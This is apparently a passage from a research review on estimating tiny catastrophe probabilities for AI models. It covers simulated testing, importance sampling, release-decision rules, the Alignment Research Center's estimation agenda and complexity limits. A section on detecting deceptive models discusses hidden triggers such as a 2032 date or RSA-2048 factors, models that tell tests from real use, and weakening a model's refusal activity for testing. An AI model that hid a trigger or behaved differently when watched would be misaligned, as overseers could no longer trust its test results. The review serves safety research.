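- They expected the simulation to predict better than an assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The results did not support this. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.
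- They expected it to beat estimates from OpenAI's existing collection of difficult prompts. It did so on 6 of the 9 kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.
- They expected no new kind of misaligned behaviour to occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their search found none.

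The June post describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them in advance. The full paper, from July, corrects this. The team filed its first predictions on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the following day, so the final predictions were still blind to them.

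OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages (a probability of 5 × 10^-6). This limit is 500 million times the threshold of 10^-14. In a service with 10^12 queries a year, a fault just below the limit could occur almost five million times a year without the simulation measuring it.

The smallest probability that testing can measure is higher for faults nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues assume that their search will detect any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour could by chance appear less often than average, so they require an expected count of about 20, which is a rate of 2.86 × 10^-5, or one in 35,000 conversations.

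Models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them, so another advantage of the simulation is that it is harder to distinguish from real use than a traditional test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it picked out nearly all of the traditional ones but labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on outside systems. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers instead simulated about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use, an AI judge could hardly tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

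### Importance sampling

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could use importance sampling to look for rarer failures, by drawing more heavily on conversations in which failures are likely. (Other methods try to calculate the probability from the network's internal workings.)

To estimate the chance of a harmful response to one query, a tester first makes an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses much more often. The tester collects n responses from the altered model and runs the detector on each. Every harmful response x then receives a weight equal to the probability P(x) that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability Q(x) that the altered model would. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by n:

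p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the harmful responses.

Suppose only one of the original model's possible responses is harmful. The original model gives it with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered model gives it half the time. That response's weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 100 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, the true probability. The standard error is about 10% of the true value. Sampling from the original model would take about a million responses to reach the same precision.

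In theory, a single sample could be enough. If the altered model produced only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model does, every weight would equal the true probability of a harmful response. Building such a model would require knowing every harmful response and its probability in advance.

The main danger is that the altered model may rarely or never produce some of the harmful responses that the original model can give. If 99% of the risk comes from a kind of response that the altered model gives once in a million samples, a test with 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. Those samples may all give similar results, which would make the estimate look precise even though it is 100 times too low. If the altered model can produce every harmful response, the method is correct on average, but only because an occasional sample with an enormous weight offsets many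 estimates that are too low.

### Making a model less safe in order to test it

Angell and colleagues create their altered models by changing the model's internal activity as it runs. They compare this activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern associated with refusing, then weaken it so the model refuses less often. They can keep the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities for each next token and by switching to the original model after the first part of a response. They choose the settings using 10% of the requests.

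The method's estimates match those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 with 500 samples, but that is still ten orders of magnitude above 10^-14. It also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, and saved the most samples when the fault was rare.

The comparison with direct sampling used 10,000 responses per request. A request that produced no harmful responses in that sample could still produce one with a probability of up to 0.03%. Ten harmful responses would be consistent with a probability from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10^-12, which a sample of this size cannot check. In one case the method gave an estimate of exactly zero for a request and 14% for a reworded version of it.

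The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester could not use it on a model available only through a company's website. It also estimates the risk for one request at a time, so it does not give p directly.

### Searching for the inputs that fail

Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the inputs instead of the responses. Their title refers to "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, which allows one failure in 100,000. They took nine school-level maths problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times, and its most common answer counted as final.

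The failures were very unevenly spread. In a problem about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to exploit such patterns. They first sample all the versions equally, see which ones fail, and then sample more heavily from versions with names and numbers similar to those in the failures. After ten rounds, they use weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

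In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. Most reductions were much smaller, though usually more than a factor of 2, and a few tests showed no reduction. The method worked best when failures were rare and concentrated in a few versions.

The lowest nonzero failure rate that Kim and colleagues measured was 1.7 × 10^-4, for gpt-oss-20b on one of the problems. This is 17 times too high for five nines and 17 billion times the threshold of 10^-14. For combinations of model and problem that produced no failures, they give an upper bound of 5.3 × 10^-6, from a 99% confidence interval and a million evaluations. That would be enough for five nines, but the evaluations reused a stored set of 16 to 40 answers for each version of a problem, so they provide less evidence than a million fresh trials. Even if the bound is correct, it is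 530 million times the threshold of 10^-14.

A 156-fold reduction would bring the 3 × 10^14 trials down to about 2 × 10^12, or two years of traffic. Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials by a larger factor when failures are rarer, if the tester knows where failures are likely. The cross-entropy method has to learn this from failures it has already found, so if a round finds none, the next round samples the same way. Kim and colleagues' largest searches used a million runs over the ten rounds. If p were 10^-14, a search of that size would have about a one in 100 million chance of finding even one failure.

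## How accurate must an estimate be for each decision it informs?

Testing cannot measure a probability of 10^-14, so a developer who needs an estimate that small must use a method whose errors may be large. Whether those errors matter depends on the decision. An estimate that is always a million times too high could still be good enough for training a safer model, even if it is useless for deciding whether to approve a release.

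| Decision | Accuracy needed | Errors that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Release a system or not | Within a factor of k, for a system with p below τ/k² | Errors that leave the estimate well below τ |
| Choose the safer of two systems | Within a factor smaller than the square root of the ratio between their risks | Errors that multiply both estimates by the same amount |
| Train a model to be safer | A fall in the estimate must mean a fall in p | A constant factor of any size |
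| Tell a deceptive model from a benign one | Within a factor smaller than the square root of the ratio between their risks | Errors of many orders of magnitude, if the ratio is large enough |
| Weigh benefit against expected harm | Within a factor smaller than the ratio between benefit and harm | Errors on hazards that add little to the expected harm |

### Releasing a system

If an estimate p̂ is within a factor of k of p, the decision-maker can use the threshold test described earlier and approve a system only if p̂ ≤ τ/k. No system with p above τ passes this test, while every system with p ≤ τ/k² passes because its estimate is at most kp. A system with p between τ/k² and τ is safe enough but may fail the test.

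A larger k therefore makes the decision-maker refuse more safe systems, without letting more dangerous ones through. For τ = 10^-14 and 10^12 queries a year, the rule gives these results.

| k | Highest estimate that passes | Highest p that is certain to pass | Yearly chance of catastrophe at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^-15 | 4.4 × 10^-15 | 0.44% |
| 10 | 10^-15 | 10^-16 | 0.01% |
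| 1,000 | 10^-17 | 10^-20 | 0.000001% |

Whether a k of 1,000 is too large depends on how safe the systems are. Good systems will all pass if their p is about 10^-30, but if it is about 10^-15, the rule may exclude them all, and people would lose any benefits they would have brought.

The decision-maker can also approve a smaller release. The budget allows δ/(kp̂) queries. With an estimate of 10^-14 and k = 10, the system could answer 10^11 queries, or a tenth of a year's traffic. With k = 2, it could answer half a year's traffic.

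When p is well below τ, greater relative accuracy does not improve this decision. If p is 10^-20, estimates of 10^-18 and 10^-22 both lead to approval. Even an estimate of zero would be enough if the method guaranteed that p is below τ whenever it returns zero. A search that returns zero because it found no failures does not guarantee this.

Underestimating the risk can lead a decision-maker to approve an unsafe system, while overestimating it can only lead them to refuse a safe one. Suppose the estimate p̂ may be too low by up to a factor of a or too high by up to a factor of b. The decision-maker should then approve a system only when p̂ ≤ τ/a, because approving whenever p̂ ≤ τ could let through a system with p as high as aτ. Under the stricter rule, every system with p ≤ τ/(ab) will pass, but safe systems with p between τ/(ab) and τ may be refused.

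Parulekar and Liu found that the best estimator depends on how harmful overestimates are compared with underestimates. They compared several methods on language models with one, two and four layers. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Their own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from case to case. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally harmful, their method did better on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates did much more harm, quadratic logit decomposition did better. They suggest that an audit for catastrophic risk should tolerate many false alarms to avoid underestimates, while everyday product oversight should only mildly favor overestimates.

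They also describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees. A decision-maker who used the estimates would have no proven value of k to put into the release rule.

### Choosing between two systems

A developer may have to choose between two models, or between two safeguards for the same model. Suppose system A's true risk, p_A, is higher than system B's, p_B, and each estimate is within a factor of k of the true risk. A's estimate is at least p_A/k and B's is at most kp_B, so A is certain to have the higher estimate only if p_A is more than k² times p_B.

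With k = 10, two systems' risks must differ by a factor of more than 100 for the developer to rank them. If the risks differ by a factor of two, the developer needs a k below √2, or about 1.4. Even the median error that OpenAI reported for much more common faults, a factor of 1.5, would be too large.

A developer choosing between safeguards should compare the risks that remain with each one in place. A filter that blocks 99% of catastrophic responses leaves ten times as much risk as one that blocks 99.9%, though the two may look similar. Ranking them correctly requires a k below about 3.2.

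A method can still rank two systems correctly if it overestimates both risks by the same factor, even a factor of 1,000. But the errors of the methods that Parulekar and Liu tested varied across the output tokens whose probabilities they estimated, with a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. If the errors for two systems were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, the chance of ranking the systems wrongly would be about 36% if their risks differed by a factor of two, and about 12% if they differed by a factor of ten.

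Ranking two systems by safety may not matter if both fit the 1% budget. With a p of 10^-16 for one and 10^-18 for the other, the yearly chances of catastrophe are 0.01% and 0.0001%. A decision-maker whose only rule is the budget could pick the more useful system. If both systems exceed the budget, knowing which is safer doesn't justify releasing either. The ranking matters most when the developer is going to run one anyway, for example when a new model would replace one that people already use.

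Even then, a developer may care only about differences above a certain size, in which case an additive guarantee is enough. If each estimate is within ε of the truth, the system with the lower estimate has a p at most 2ε higher than the other's. With ε = 10^-16, choosing the wrong system adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk.

### Training a model to be safer

In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, distinguishes two uses of risk estimates. A developer can cite an estimate in a safety case as a real probability of catastrophe, or use it only as a number to reduce during training.

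A real probability has to reflect the queries people will send. Matolcsi gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10^-12. If instead one in a hundred of the extremely untrue prompts also has the other two properties, the chance is 2 × 10^-6, which is 250,000 times higher, and the sample would still probably contain no such prompt. Studying the model more closely may not help, because how often the properties occur together depends on what people send.

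Michael Winer, in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), proposes learning such facts from samples of real data and analyzing only the model in detail. Unlike the data, the model may have been shaped by training to fool its testers. Winer adds that the Center has spent very little time on this problem.

When an estimate is used for training, the input distribution does not have to resemble real use. An attacker looks for distributions on which the estimate is high, and the developer then trains the model to lower it. Wu and Hilton point out that when the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, the common practice of finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. An estimation method that does not need to find failing inputs could reduce the risk of failures nobody has discovered.

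For guiding training, only changes in the estimate matter. An estimate that is always a million times too high still halves whenever p halves, so it guides training as well as p would. If the error varies but stays within a factor of k, large changes are still informative. When the estimate falls by a factor of F, the ratio of the old p to the new p is at least F/k². With k = 10, a millionfold fall in the estimate means p has fallen at least 10,000-fold. After a twofold fall in the estimate, p could have risen by a factor of up to 50.

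The value of k must also hold for the models that training produces, which is a harder requirement. Training can exploit whatever an estimate leaves out, and Schwarzer and Niekum used their password score to check for this. An estimator that was accurate to within a factor of ten before training could give estimates that are far too low afterwards. Matolcsi raises this concern, and Winer's plan calls for an estimator that stays reliable when a developer trains against it. Matolcsi thinks better adversarial training would be useful even if the numbers had no exact meaning, but that limiting the worst-case risk would eventually require real probabilities.

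Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tried training on an estimate of this kind. They calculate a simple network's average output from its weights, without running the network on sampled inputs. The result changes smoothly with the weights, so they can train on it. They trained a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random network with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, possibly because the calculation has good guarantees only for random networks and training makes a network less random. They did not try to remove a rare failure.

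### Detecting a deceptive model

The Alignment Research Center argues that a rough estimate could expose a deceptive model. This argument relies on the model making mistakes. Such a model would try to cause harm only in real use, but it would probably mistake a test for real use now and then. Even if these mistakes were extremely rare, they would be much more common than a benign model's accidents.

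Estimates accurate to within a factor of k can separate two systems if their risks differ by a factor of more than k². The Center describes a detector that flags an output only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once. If each of these has a probability of 1 in 100 and they are independent, the chance of all 20 is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. Suppose a benign model triggers the detector at this rate and a deceptive model triggers it once in 10^12 queries. The rates differ by a factor of 10^28, so each estimate could be wrong by a factor of almost 10^14 in either direction, and a cut-off of 10^-26 would still separate the models.

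If benign models were this safe, release decisions would not need accurate estimates either, because a model with a p of 10^-40 passes the release rule for any k up to 10^13.

However, a method that makes only small errors on benign models could make an enormous one on a deceptive model. An estimator that multiplied the 20 probabilities could give 10^-40 for the deceptive model too, which would be too low by a factor of 10^28, because a single plan can produce all 20 features together. The estimator can be imprecise, but it has to find the part of the model that causes deliberate harm.

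*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and behaves normally until it finds them. Testers would struggle to write fake news articles from 2032 that were consistent enough to pass its checks. They could instead fill in details such as the president's name at random, so that at least a few of the possible articles would pass. An estimator that examined the network might find three neurons that each check one detail, and calculate that the model would cause harm if all three were active. The developer could then reject or retrain the model without finding an article that triggers it. The exact probability matters little because it depends on how the testers chose to randomise the articles.

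The catastrophe detector can miss most catastrophes and still be good enough. If it recognises only one in 1,000 of the deceptive model's catastrophic actions, the measured rate falls from 10^-12 to 10^-15, which is still 10^25 times the benign rate. To hide completely, the model would have to choose only catastrophes that the detector never recognises.

False alarms can also hide the difference between the two models. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a billion, both models have a measured rate of about 10^-9, and the deceptive model's extra 10^-12 is smaller than the error of any realistic estimate. Wu and Hilton therefore say that the definition of catastrophe must be strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident. Such a strict definition is hard to combine with a detector that catches every catastrophe. The Center suggests using a weaker, trusted AI system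 as the detector and having it flag anything it can't interpret, which would catch more catastrophes but also cause more false alarms.

The test distribution must also include something that would make the deceptive model misbehave. Matolcsi repeats an example from Paul Christiano in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. The chance of guessing a factor at random is roughly 1 in 10^308, far below a cut-off of 10^-26, so the model would pass.

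Hilton suggests that testers might describe a distribution without being able to produce examples from it. For instance, they could ask about all inputs that a certain scrambling function turns into a long string of zeros, even if nobody can find one. A good enough estimator might be able to use that description, but the testers would still have to think of the right kind of trigger.

A model that acts at random would be easier to detect. The Center notes that a model could cause harm with a constant probability, low enough to get through training but high enough that the model would eventually act in deployment. To have an even chance of acting during a year of 10^12 queries, it would need a p of about 7 × 10^-13. This is 70 times τ, so the release rule would block the model whatever its motives, as long as the estimate was within a factor of k.

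The Center accepts that accurate estimation is computationally infeasible in general and hopes instead to match what the model, or the process that trained it, "knows" about the chance of catastrophe. Matolcsi, who worked at the Center for a year, still cannot explain what it would mean to know as much as the training process. If the aim is to learn how likely a scheming model thinks its trigger is to occur, Matolcsi sees this as the older, unsolved problem of finding out what a model believes when it is hiding its beliefs. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

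### Sharing a budget and weighing harm against benefit

The union bound also applies when a model can cause more than one kind of catastrophe, so a developer can multiply the estimate for each kind by its own k, add the results and compare the total with τ. Here is an example with invented figures.

| Hazard | Estimate of p | k | Upper limit on p | Share of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 4 × 10^-15 | 2 | 8 × 10^-15 | 80% |
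| Biological weapon | 10^-17 | 100 | 10^-15 | 10% |
| Loss of control over AI | 10^-19 | 1,000 | 10^-16 | 1% |

The total is 91% of τ, so the system passes. The estimate for loss of control may be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but a perfect estimate would free less than 1% of the budget. Reducing k for cyberattacks from 2 to 1.5 would free 20% of it. If the developer had given each hazard a fixed third of the budget, the system would have failed because of the cyberattack risk, even though the total is below τ.

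A budget of this kind counts every catastrophe equally. A decision-maker weighing risks against benefits needs the expected harm from each hazard, which is N × p × H, where H is the harm one catastrophe would do. Suppose that a cyberattack would kill 1,000 people, a biological weapon a million and a loss of control a billion. Using the estimates in the table, the expected deaths per year are 4, 10 and 100. Loss of control used only 1% of the budget but accounts for almost 90% of the expected deaths.

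Relative accuracy far below τ now matters. If the system is expected to save 10,000 lives a year, its benefit is almost 90 times the estimated harm. But with a k of 1,000, loss of control alone could cause up to 100,000 expected deaths a year, so the decision-maker cannot tell whether the benefit exceeds the harm. Reducing that k to 10 would lower the upper limit for all three hazards to about 2,000 deaths a year, and the benefit would clearly be larger.

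An additive guarantee that is strong enough for a release decision may be far too weak for this one. An ε of 10^-15 is only a tenth of τ, but over a year of 10^12 queries, with a billion deaths at stake, it leaves the expected death toll uncertain by a million.

Expected harm also depends on the average of the possible values of p, which can be much higher than a typical value. If p is equally likely to be 10^-18 or 10^-14, the average is about 5 × 10^-15. Using the midpoint in orders of magnitude, 10^-16, would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of 50.

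The estimate of H may be just as uncertain as the estimate of p. If a developer knows H only to within a factor of 100 and p to within a factor of 2, their estimate of expected harm could be wrong by a factor of 200. Knowing p exactly would only reduce that to a factor of 100.

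## Can a neural network's tiny output probabilities be computed at all?

A neural network is a fixed list of arithmetic operations, so a developer could in principle calculate p exactly by running the network on every possible input. But there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is too many to run. A practical method would need a shortcut that calculates how often the network fails from its weights. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, suggests that no shortcut works for every network.

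### A logic problem inside a network

The argument starts from a puzzle called 3-SAT. It concerns formulas whose variables are each true or false, such as this one from the Alignment Research Center:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Each bracket is a clause, and an assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Of the 32 possible assignments, 20 satisfy this formula. 3-SAT asks whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. Checking an assignment is easy, but in the worst case every known method of finding a satisfying one takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. A fast method for 3-SAT would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that 3-SAT has no fast method.

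Any formula with n variables and C clauses can be turned into a small network:

1. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and count "not x" as 1 − x. For each clause, a unit adds up the three terms to get s and outputs max(0, 1 − s). The result is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
2. A final unit adds up these outputs to get f, the number of failed clauses, and outputs max(0, 1 − f). The result is 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise.
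3. The input distribution sets each variable by a fair coin flip, and the catastrophe detector flags an output of 1.

The probability p is then the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, which is 20/32 or 0.625 in the example.

Suppose a fast method gave an estimate p̂ within a factor of k of p for every network. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, p is 0, and the guarantee p/k ≤ p̂ ≤ kp forces p̂ to be 0. If it has at least one, p is at least 2^-n, so p̂ is at least 2^-n/k, which is above zero. Checking whether p̂ is zero would therefore solve 3-SAT. The size of k makes no difference, so an estimate within a factor of 10^100 is as hard to guarantee as one within a factor of 2. A threshold test with its threshold just below 2^-n would also solve 3-SAT, however wide its gap.

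A fixed additive error is much easier to achieve, because ordinary sampling provides it for any formula. A modest sample cannot distinguish 0 from 2^-n, but the additive guarantee does not require that.

The argument is about how the amount of computation grows as probabilities shrink, so it does not make any one threshold impossible to test. For τ = 10^-14, the roughly 6 × 10^15 runs calculated earlier are enough for any network. A formula with 300 variables could have a p as low as 5 × 10^-91, which would fit any realistic risk budget if the inputs were coin flips. If 3-SAT is as hard as it seems, the argument rules out a replacement for sampling that works on every network and needs only modestly more computation each time τ falls tenfold. This difficulty is a bigger problem for a developer looking for hidden triggers, because an attacker may supply the one input that satisfies the formula.

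A catastrophe that can happen in any of several simple, known ways is easier to measure than one that needs hundreds of interlocking conditions to hold at once. The first kind has a formula with the "and"s and "or"s swapped, which is true whenever every condition on at least one of several lists holds. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate* (2026) explains that fast methods can estimate p for such formulas to within a small factor, even when p is tiny. Each list shows which assignments satisfy it, so an algorithm can sample those directly instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance.

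### Upper bounds are no easier

A developer who only needs a safe upper bound, which may be far too high but never too low, can still face this difficulty. Suppose a fast method always gives a valid bound U, and U is below 2^-n whenever the formula has no satisfying assignment. If the formula does have one, p is at least 2^-n, so U must be at least 2^-n too. Comparing U with 2^-n would then solve 3-SAT.

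The method can avoid the contradiction by returning the vacuous bound U = 1 for some formulas. If 3-SAT is hard, any fast method whose upper bounds are never too low must return a bound of at least 2^-n for some networks that can never fail. A fast method could still prove good bounds for particular networks, as long as it does worse on others.

Searching longer for a proof might not help either. Most complexity theorists expect that some formulas with no satisfying assignment have no short proof of that fact, so even checking a proof would take too long.

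### Estimates for typical formulas

The Alignment Research Center's reply to the hardness argument is that a useful estimate can still exist, because a developer does not face the worst possible network. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight ways of setting them, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent of one another, the probability of satisfying all C of them would be

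(7/8)^C.

For the three-clause example, this gives 0.67, close to the true value of 0.625. With 241 clauses it gives about 10^-14, and calculating it doesn't require finding a satisfying assignment.

The result is exactly the average over random formulas, though it is a guess for any single formula. For any fixed assignment, if we choose at random whether each variable in each clause appears with a "not", each clause holds with probability 7/8, independently of the others.

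An estimate of p can be right on average without being within any factor of the true value. In another of the Center's examples, each function has N possible inputs. Half of the functions never output 1, the other half output 1 on exactly one input, and telling the two kinds apart is computationally hard. A reasonable estimate of p is 1/(2N), the average over both kinds. This is half the true value for functions that output 1 on one input. For functions that never output 1, the true value is zero, so the estimate isn't within any factor of it.

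The independence estimate can also be badly wrong for a formula with a pattern. Suppose that 241 clauses use only 20 variables and the word "not" never appears. Setting every variable to true satisfies the whole formula, so p is at least 2^-20, or about 10^-6. The estimate of 10^-14 is therefore at least 90 million times too low. The Center's first refinement corrects this by making a separate estimate for each possible number of true variables and averaging them. Another refinement accounts for the effect of a single variable. If a variable appears in 20 clauses and never with a "not", setting it to true satisfies all 20, and accounting for this raises the estimate about sevenfold. Combining such corrections for many variables is harder. The Center suggests linear regression, which reduces the average squared error but can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

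Researchers have made more progress on random formulas than the worst case would suggest. *Counting Solutions to Random CNF Formulas*, by Galanis, Goldberg and colleagues, gave the first efficient algorithm for approximately counting the solutions of random formulas with many clauses per variable. The number of clauses per variable it allows grows exponentially with clause length. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2026, describes a method for random 3-SAT formulas that roughly matches the accuracy of sampling for the same amount of work, without drawing samples. Both results are consistent with the hardness argument because neither covers every formula.

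### Knowing as much as the training process

Training selects a network's weights for how they behave, so a trained network is not random. The Center compares this with a process that picks a formula because many assignments satisfy it. Treating that formula as random would give a terrible estimate of how many assignments do. But the process that picked the formula used information that would allow a better estimate, and it did so without unlimited computing power. The Center therefore hopes for estimates that are "competitive" with the model or with its training. The estimator would begin by treating the network as random and then update its estimate as training added structure.

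Matolcsi, who doubts that this standard has a clear meaning, gives an example in *Low Probability Estimation* of a question the method would eventually have to answer. If someone gives ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary, what is the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you"? The reply could reach those words through a huge number of unlikely stories, and Matolcsi does not see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds.

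Matolcsi also argues that tracking probabilities across a whole distribution of inputs is the wrong way to find a scheming model's own estimate of how likely its trigger is to appear, because the model forms that estimate in a single episode of planning. This objection applies if the standard means matching the model's estimate.

Even if the standard made sense, it would not provide the k that a release decision needs. A model may contain no information about how often users will send the prompts that make it misbehave, so an estimate that matched the information in the model could be wrong by any factor.

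The Alignment Research Center has since replaced the idea of knowledge with something easier to test. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes a "matching sampling principle", a conjecture about what estimators can achieve. An estimator receives a network's weights and an "explanation", a string of data about the network's structure that is at most about as long as the weights. It may use as much computation as running the network m times, and its average squared error must be no larger than that of m random samples. It must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from how the network works.

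The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an illustration. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a function's average output is 0, but the function then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampling method would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic method would use 1 for only those 100 inputs and keep 0 for all the others until there was a structural reason to change it. The aim is to avoid being misled by a model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

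It must also be possible to find the explanation. In one version of the principle, a second algorithm runs during training and builds the explanation as the weights change, using about as much computation as the training itself. The Center would consider it well worth doubling the computation to avoid catastrophe.

The principle partly answers Matolcsi's doubt about the standard's meaning, because anyone can check whether a method does as well as sampling. However, its standard of accuracy is additive, so an estimator that always answers zero can meet it for rare events. If p is 10^-14, a million samples have a typical error of 10^-10, or 10,000 times p. The Center's argument for rare catastrophes therefore also depends on the hope that a mechanistic method able to match sampling on every kind of network would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. The squared error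 is also averaged over many related questions. The Center does not require accuracy on each one, because some questions could encode an arbitrary computer program that the explanation would not cover.

### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton ran the first direct test on three language models, with one, two and four layers, that were small enough to measure the true probabilities by brute force. The model giving its highest score to a particular token, such as "tree", stood in for a catastrophe. They ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each of eight artificial distributions, and usually picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. A token with a probability of 10^-9 comes up only about four times in 2^32 runs, so its measured probability is uncertain by roughly half.

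Each estimation method could use about 2^16 runs, or 65,536. Ordinary sampling with so few runs would almost always return zero. Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and use importance sampling to correct for the search:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling calculates how much each possible input token tends to raise the target's score, then makes the helpful ones more common. It treats each position in the input separately, so it can miss combinations, such as a target that scores highly only when the last two tokens match.
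- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs. It changes one token at a time and favours changes that raise the target's score, so it can find such combinations.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without needing an example of the rare event:

- Gaussian Logit Difference measures how far the target's score usually falls short of the highest score, and uses a bell curve to estimate how often the gap would close.
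- Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the activity just before the model scores the tokens and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. A sorting trick makes this almost as cheap as processing the real records.

The recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent, and it helps most when both contribute equally to the rare event. In that ideal case, the method needs about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p. For p = 10^-14, that is ten million samples, or about five minutes of traffic at 10^12 queries a year.

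The search methods performed best. Wu and Hilton rank the methods mainly by a score designed for small probabilities, but they also give squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table shows these errors as the typical factor by which each method was wrong.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
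| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Its typical error was still a factor of 5, compared with a factor of 14 for a single well-chosen guess applied to all the tokens. Results varied widely between input distributions.

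These figures overstate how accurate every method would be in practice. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. Someone estimating the chance of a real catastrophe would have no true probabilities to fit. Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved with many more samples but levelled off at a worse result than the search methods. Its main weakness was therefore the assumption of independence, which more data would not fix.

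Matolcsi counts the experiment as a negative result for the Center's approach, since the method based on the Center's ideas performed worse. In the talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton agrees that search methods are currently ahead. But the extrapolation method used only the model's last layer, and Hilton expects a successful method to make much more use of earlier layers.

In other cases, any search must fail. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, so a search would find nothing and estimate the probability as zero. But treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of 2^-256, or about 10^-77. Real catastrophes may fall between these extremes. They would involve long replies or sequences of actions, while the experiment tested only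 single tokens and inputs whose tokens were chosen independently.

### Networks with random weights

The Center then turned to simpler networks, where it could prove results. Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs follow a bell curve. They try to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights.

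Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the whole distribution of activity through the network, using a series of summary numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones show how much the units vary and how they vary together, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. At each layer, the method calculates how the weights change the cumulants, then approximates the effect of the units' activation function, such as the rule that sets negative values to zero. It ignores cumulants above a chosen order. Tracking one more order divides the squared error by roughly the network's width, n, but multiplies the computation by about the same factor.

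The basic version of the method only matches sampling's trade-off between error and work, but storing the cumulants more compactly makes it faster. Wu and colleagues prove that this compact version can reach an average squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a squared error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as the network gets wider. The guarantee bounds the additive error on average over random networks, so it does not limit the relative error for a rare event in any one network.

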